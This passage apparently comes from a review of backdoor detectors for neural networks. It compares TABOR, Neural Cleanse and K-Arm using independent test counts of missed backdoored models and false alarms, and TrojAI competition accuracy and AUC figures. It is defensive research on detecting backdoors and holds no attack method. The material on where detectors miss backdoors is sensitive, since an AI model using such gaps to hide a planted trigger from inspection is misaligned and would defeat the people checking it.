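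Tests by other groups only partly support TABOR's perfect detection rate. In tests by Dong and colleagues, TABOR missed 14 of 429 backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse missed 8. TABOR raised fewer false alarms, flagging 5 of 143 clean models compared with 10 for Neural Cleanse, which is consistent with its aim of rejecting accidental triggers. The triggers were tiny, so these tests provided little evidence of TABOR's strength on larger ones.

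The claims for K-Arm have stronger support. Its developers reported an average accuracy of 89% on published models from the second to fourth TrojAI rounds, and Purdue's entries had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on the hidden models from the same rounds. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, and the entries may have combined K-Arm with other techniques. But a detector that gave only yes-or-no answers and was correct for about 90% of both clean and backdoored models would have an AUC of about 0.90, so the published and hidden results are broadly consistent.
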